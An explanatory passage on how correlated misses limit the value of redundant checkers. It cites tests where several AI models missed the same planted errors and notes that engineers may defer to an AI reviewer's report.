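Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 30%, and the second checker adds nothing. If the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 18% get past both, twice as many as if their misses were independent.

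Running more copies of a checker can't catch errors that every copy misses. If 10% of the errors are of this kind, at least 10% will remain however many copies the office runs. By comparison, five independent checkers would together miss only 0.2% of the errors.

In the callout test by Mankodiya and colleagues, the models missed almost all the same errors. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each found the two errors that were visible in the text and none of the ten visual ones. Together they found only two of the 12 errors, whereas two independent checkers that each find two would together find between three and four on average. Opus 4.6, from a different company, also caught none of the visual errors.

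The overlap was smaller in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which planted errors in scientific papers and compared what Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models found with the same reviewing software. All three found about 32% of the errors that at least one of them found. If each had found half of the errors independently, the figure would have been 14%. Under that assumption, the models tended to miss the same errors, but a second model would still have found some that the first missed. An interviewee in the survey by Newman and colleagues also said that several AI reviewers sometimes catch the same issues.

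Sumner gave the reviewer a fresh session, which prevents it from inheriting the writer's reasoning for a particular change but doesn't remove mistakes that both copies learned in training. Most of the 19 faults in Bun came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A writer and a reviewer based on the same model could easily both misjudge such code, although nobody tested whether a different model would have done better.

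Combining different kinds of checks should help more. A program that recalculates the beam from the drawn bars reliably checks the arithmetic but can't detect a missing duct, while an AI model that reads the brief might detect the missing duct but misread a bar. An engineer who checks the design separately may catch some of what both miss. But people tend to accept a machine's advice, so an engineer who reads the AI's report first may skip whatever it did not flag. If the engineer and the AI would each miss 30% of the errors alone, both would miss the same error 9% of the time if their misses were independent, but that share could rise towards 30% if the engineer relied on the AI's report.
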